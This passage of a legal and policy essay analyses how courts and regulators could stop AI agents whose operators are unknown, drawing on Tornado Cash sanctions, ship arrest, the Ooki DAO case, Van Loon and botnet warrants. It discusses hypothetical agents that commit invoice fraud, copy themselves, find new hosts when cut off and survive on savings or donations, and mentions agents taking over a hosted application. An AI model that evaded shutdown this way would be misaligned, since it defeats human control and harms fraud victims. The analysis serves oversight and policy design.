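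Money was apparently not the holdouts' motive. Blocks containing these transactions paid lower fees than other blocks, and Brownworth and colleagues think the motive was philosophical. This makes enforcement harder, because a fine larger than a builder's profit may not deter someone acting on principle. The response to the 2023 ruling is more encouraging for regulators, as it suggests that many builders had been waiting to learn what the law required.

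The effects also outlasted the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear recovery by 19 June. Three months is a short time, however, and they could not observe activity that had moved to private channels. They also had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so they cannot say how much use would have declined anyway.

### Where the comparison with an AI agent fails

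A smart contract costs almost nothing while nobody is using it. Users pay a fee for each transaction, and thousands of computers keep the code whether or not anyone calls it, so Tornado Cash could go a year without users and still work. An agent is much easier to stop in this respect, because it has to keep paying for a machine that can run its model. A processor at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year.

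An AI agent also runs in fewer places than Tornado Cash. Almost everyone who maintains Ethereum would have had to cooperate to end Tornado Cash, but the owner of a single machine can shut down the copy of an agent running on it.

Other differences make the agent harder to stop than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash needed a crowd of willing users, and sanctions frightened them away. The victims of false invoices never chose to use the agent, so a public warning will protect only those who hear it and can recognise the fraud. The sanctions also listed the addresses of contracts that could not change, whereas an agent can alter its behaviour when a supplier refuses it, so a regulator would have to keep updating its orders.

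Tornado Cash is therefore good evidence that intermediaries can greatly reduce the use of a program nobody controls. It is weaker evidence about how long an AI agent would keep running if intermediaries cut it off, because the agent needs more from its suppliers than Tornado Cash does but can also look for new ones.

### When a reduction becomes an ending

For Tornado Cash, no reduction in use amounts to a shutdown. An agent has a minimum income below which it cannot continue, so a throttle on its income can eventually end it. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a week, spends $400 on computing and other costs, and has saved $5,000. It keeps going after any fall in income of up to 60%. Beyond that, it lives on its savings:

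| Fall in income | Weekly result | Weeks until the savings run out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $100 surplus | They do not run out |
| 72% | $120 shortfall | 42 |
| 90% | $300 shortfall | 17 |
| 100% | $400 shortfall | 13 |

Even cutting off all income takes three months to stop this agent, which is too slow for most emergencies. The agent might also reduce its costs by working less, in which case it would run more slowly for longer instead of shutting down. If its host refuses service, the agent stops at once, but only until it finds another host. The two measures work better together, since an agent that is losing money each week has less to spend on a new machine.

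Outside money can undo both. People who enjoyed the Spore.fun experiment or hoped to profit from it paid for its agents, and admirers could donate to an agent after its income had stopped. Sanctions could deter many donors, as they deterred many users of Tornado Cash, but one generous donor might be enough to keep an agent running.

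## What the law allows when no defendant appears

A lawsuit normally begins with service, the formal delivery of papers that tell the defendant about the case. The defendant can then dispute the facts, and the court can fine a defendant who loses or order them to stop. If the operator of an AI agent cannot be identified, nobody receives the papers. A court may still be able to order the company hosting the agent to switch off the machine, because it can serve that company. But the court needs a legal ground for commanding a company that has done nothing wrong, and there may be nobody in court to argue that the investigators have the wrong machine.

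American law has procedures for absent defendants. A court can hear a case against property itself, allow an unusual form of service and then enter a default judgment, or issue a warrant for computers whose owners are unknown. These procedures were not designed for AI agents, and each depends on something that an agent may lack.

### How a court arrests a ship

An action in rem is a legal proceeding against a thing rather than against a person. It suits maritime law because a ship can do great damage and then sail away, while its owner may be abroad. In an American federal court, the process goes roughly like this:

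1. Someone with a claim files a complaint against the ship, which must be within the court's district when the arrest takes place.
2. The court issues a warrant and a U.S. marshal takes possession of the ship. If that is impractical, the marshal posts the papers in a conspicuous place on board and leaves copies with whoever is in charge.
3. Anyone who claims to own the ship normally has 14 days from the arrest to file a statement of interest, and another 21 days to answer the complaint. If the ship has not been released after 14 days, the claimant must publish a notice in a newspaper.
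4. The owner can recover the ship by posting security, such as a bond, and can demand a prompt hearing at which the claimant has to justify the arrest.
5. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claim from the proceeds. An owner who turns up after the sale can usually claim only what is left of the money.

Arresting a ship prevents further harm and gives the owner a strong reason to appear. But if the owner never appears, the claimant can collect no more than the ship is worth. If a $2 million ship causes $5 million in damage, $3 million remains unpaid.

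### Treating an ownerless agent like a ship

Leibo and colleagues would apply this reasoning to AI agents whose owners are dead or unknown. They regard legal personhood as a divisible bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because it is useful. A court could therefore penalise an agent without anyone deciding whether it is conscious or giving it the right to vote. After a judgment against the agent, the court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software. The agent would first need a stable identity, from either a registry or a cryptographic address, so that courts could name and sanction it.

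This proposal removes the need to find an owner, but there is still nothing like a ship to seize. Each ship is unique, but if a marshal seized a machine running one of the invoice agent's 200 copies, the other 199 would keep working. An absent owner would have no reason to come to court for a file that anyone can download, and nobody would buy it at auction.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the harness is no easier to seize, because it may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet. He is right that the basic program is easy to replace. The agent's wallet keys, accounts and record with past customers are harder to replace, so they are better targets.

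An agent's money is the closest equivalent to a ship, because the same funds cannot be in two places. A court can order a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to freeze them. If the agent keeps its keys in sealed hardware and never uses an exchange, the court may issue a judgment that no one can collect. The Algorithmic Corporation would put the agent's property in a company, which would make collection easier, but only for agents whose owners had set one up.

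A server, like a ship, is a single physical object, but it usually belongs to the host. Arresting a ship puts pressure on the person whose ship did the damage, while seizing a server punishes a company that rented it to a stranger, and perhaps its other customers. An order to end one program would do less collateral harm.

Congress has extended actions in rem to one digital asset, the domain name. Since 1999, a trademark owner who cannot find the person behind an infringing name has been able to sue the name itself. The trademark owner sends notice to the contact details on record and publishes it if the court requires. The court can then cancel or transfer the name. This works because a central registry decides who controls each name. A registry of AI agents would give a court something similar to cancel, but no such registry exists for copies of model weights.

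### Ooki DAO and the chat box

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, won a case against Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) that had no address and never appeared in court. Ooki DAO ran a trading program on Ethereum. Its predecessor, the company bZeroX, had handed control to the holders of a voting token in August 2021. According to the CFTC, the founders thought this would make the business "enforcement-proof". The CFTC sued in September 2022, alleging that the DAO had offered leveraged trading without registering or checking who its customers were.

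The CFTC could not find anyone authorised to accept the papers, so it submitted them through a help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on the DAO's discussion forum. Soon afterwards, a forum post acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next. Four outside groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, challenged this form of service. One of their arguments was that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet.

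Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these objections in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The token holders voted on how to use keys that could change the code, pause trading and move funds, so he treated them as an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that people can sue under its shared name. He added that fairness required this at that stage, because the program was allegedly breaking the law and "someone must be responsible".

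Besides using the chat box, the CFTC served two token holders individually. At a hearing on the objections, it told the judge for the first time that bZeroX's two founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, held tokens and lived in the United States. Orrick's *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022) instructed the CFTC to serve both men, and it did. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022) reports that Orrick considered this a "belt-and-suspenders" measure, because notice to some of the token holders was enough to notify the DAO. Still, the case is weaker support for serving a completely anonymous defendant than its reputation suggests.

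Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, so the CFTC asked for a default judgment, which a court can grant against a defendant who does not respond. In such cases, the court generally accepts the plaintiff's properly stated allegations as true and does not have to make detailed findings. Judge Orrick concluded that the DAO knew about the case and stayed away as a strategy. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also banned the DAO from trading and ordered the removal of its website, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective.

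The court's *Judgment* (2023) extended the order to American web hosts and domain-name registrars that received notice. They had to take down the DAO's trading pages, preserve the records and tell the CFTC about any other site the DAO controlled. The judgment did not address the people who run Ethereum, and Ifrah Law notes that it did not require anyone to shut down the trading program itself. The token holders had keys that could pause trading, but they did not appear in court, so the CFTC had to rely on companies that could close only the website.

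The case would help a court with an AI agent that a group of people governs by vote. It would help much less with an agent that has no human members, because an unincorporated association needs at least two people who joined by consent. California's definition, unlike the federal one, also requires a lawful purpose, which a group formed to send false invoices would not have. Orrick also based jurisdiction partly on what the founders and token holders had done in the United States. If nobody knows who runs an agent, the court would have to rely on what the agent did to people there.

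### Why unalterable code was not property

The web hosts could obey Orrick's order because they controlled the machines that held the website. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned code that nobody controls. Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the Treasury's sanctions on the service's unalterable smart contracts, which had kept running. The Treasury had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest.

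On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning certain Tornado Cash smart contracts (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*). Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that nobody can own these contracts or exclude anyone else from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) adds that even their creators could not change or remove them, and that they did not fit the Treasury's own definitions of property.

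The ruling interprets one statute, which Congress could amend, and covers only code that nobody can alter. The Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts such code with smart contracts that their operators can still change. The Treasury's power over people, bank accounts and other ordinary property did not depend on the case.

A hosted model would easily pass the court's test, because the company owns the machines and can exclude users. An open-weight model is harder to classify. The owner of a disk can keep others from using the copy on it, but nobody can stop people from using other copies of a model that is already public. The maker may claim copyright in the weights, which would be a kind of ownership but would not help it find the copies. No court has applied *Van Loon* to model weights, so it is too early to say that sanctions cannot cover them.

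The distinction also gives developers an awkward incentive to give up all control of their contracts, since doing so may let them escape the Treasury's power. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their contracts may bring them back within that power. A law requiring an override would therefore give the authorities a way to stop the program and make the program easier to treat as property.

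### Warrants for hacked computers

A botnet is a network of hacked computers that an intruder controls remotely. The owners usually do not know their machines are infected, and the police do not know who most of the owners are. Investigators once needed a separate warrant for each federal district where they wanted to search a computer. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, and can do so electronically.

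The Justice Department announced one such operation in January 2025, against PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used to steal information. PlugX already had a command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested that the command did not affect a computer's legitimate functions, then sent it to the infected machines. This removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, under nine warrants, the first from August 2024. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers, which could match the addresses to customers.

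Botnet operators who remain free can reinfect machines that have been cleaned. In August 2023, the FBI took over the servers of the Qakbot botnet and had infected computers download a program that removed the malware. The Justice Department said investigators had identified more than 700,000 infected machines, including over 200,000 in the United States, but this figure did not measure confirmed removals. Microsoft reported new Qakbot attacks that December. Emotet, another botnet, returned in November 2021, about ten months after an international police operation against it.

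These warrants would be most useful against an AI agent that copies itself onto hacked machines. They would not cover an agent on a computer that its operator had bought or rented legally, because nobody has damaged that computer. The FBI had a working delete command for PlugX and control of Qakbot's servers, but it might have no equivalent for an AI agent, particularly a sealed one. An American warrant also does not authorise deleting copies in other countries.

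| Precedent | What it supports for a service | What it supports for an artifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest of a ship | Little that an order to the provider would not achieve | Seizing machines, money or registered names; other copies keep running |
| Ooki DAO | Judgment against an absent group, with duties on its web hosts | Taking down the group's website; downloaded copies keep running |
| *Van Loon* | Treating the provider's machines and accounts as property | A limit on sanctions if nobody can own or alter the code |
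| Botnet warrants | Removing an agent from a provider's machines if it broke into them | Deleting copies from hacked machines; not from a willing owner's computer |

### Stopping the wrong system

All of these procedures make mistakes harder to catch, because the court hears mainly from the people who want the system stopped. The outside groups in the Ooki case argued about the law but disputed almost none of the facts, and in a case about an AI agent, the court is most likely to get the facts wrong.

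Delay can also be fatal. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure riders. A law on stopping AI systems has to account for both the risk of stopping too late and the risk of stopping without cause.

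Users may suffer most from an unnecessary stop. If the operator of the invoice agent also ran an honest bookkeeping service on the same machine, an order to switch off the machine could leave hundreds of shops without their accounts. The shops might not hear about the case until the service disappeared. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off British users without warning, although they had no part in the dispute.

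The authorities may also stop the wrong system. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a court could have shut down the Modal customer whose application the agents had taken over. If that customer had been a small business with an out-of-date email address, it might also have missed the notice.

Political misuse is harder to prove, but there is reason to worry about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a cyber emergency. The Fable 5 order is better evidence, because Thierer is making a prediction about a power nobody has used yet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order's legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill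 Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument as saying that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes the result as a new instrument of state power.

A known company can defend itself in court. A judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. That case did not involve a shutdown order, but it suggests why the target's ability to sue matters. An official who wanted to silence a critic's AI system would have a reason to claim that nobody knew who ran it. The CFTC may have innocently failed to mention two American token holders, but the judge in its case learned about them only because outside groups had objected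 and he held a hearing.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Officials will therefore be under pressure to act, even when no operator is present to contest the order.

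### Time limits, later review and compensation

Existing law offers some protections that a statute on AI shutdowns could adapt. The simplest is a short time limit. A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it for good cause. The other side can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. Perez's proposed emergency orders have a similar time limit.

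The time limit matters most when nobody objects. Suppose a mistaken order costs an agent's customers $10,000 a day. If it expires after 14 days, they lose $140,000. If it lasts until somebody appears in court six months later, they lose about $1.8 million. An expiry date will not help much if the judge renews the order automatically, so the authorities should have to present new evidence for each renewal, including evidence of their efforts to find the operator.

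Somebody also has to be able to challenge the order. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the company that receives an order appeal it, but the host of an anonymous agent may not care enough to do so. A statute could also give the host's customers the right to appeal. The court could also appoint a lawyer to argue for the absent operator. Venture capital firms volunteered in the Ooki DAO case, but courts should not count on that happening again.

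A court can set aside a default judgment for good cause, but this is of little use if the authorities have already deleted the system. Unless the program is plainly malware, it would be safer to suspend the agent and have the host keep an encrypted copy that cannot run.

The order should then specify what must happen before the agent can restart. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey covers this fully. Anthropic could fix the weakness in Fable 5 to get it back online, but an agent without an operator has nobody to make such a fix. A court might require somebody to take responsibility for the agent and prove that they can stop it, which would leave a truly ownerless agent suspended indefinitely.

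Compensation is the weakest of the existing protections. A private party seeking a temporary order must usually post security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt. American courts generally award damages for wrongly arresting a ship only if the party that sought the arrest acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. A host or customer who lost money because of an honest mistake in seeking an order would therefore probably bear the loss.

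A public compensation fund would be fairer to them, though officials might hesitate to act in an emergency if their own agency had to pay. Congress could avoid this by paying from general revenue. The fund could also help the authorities find operators because, as with an arrested ship, an operator who wanted the money would have to come to court and prove that the agent was theirs.
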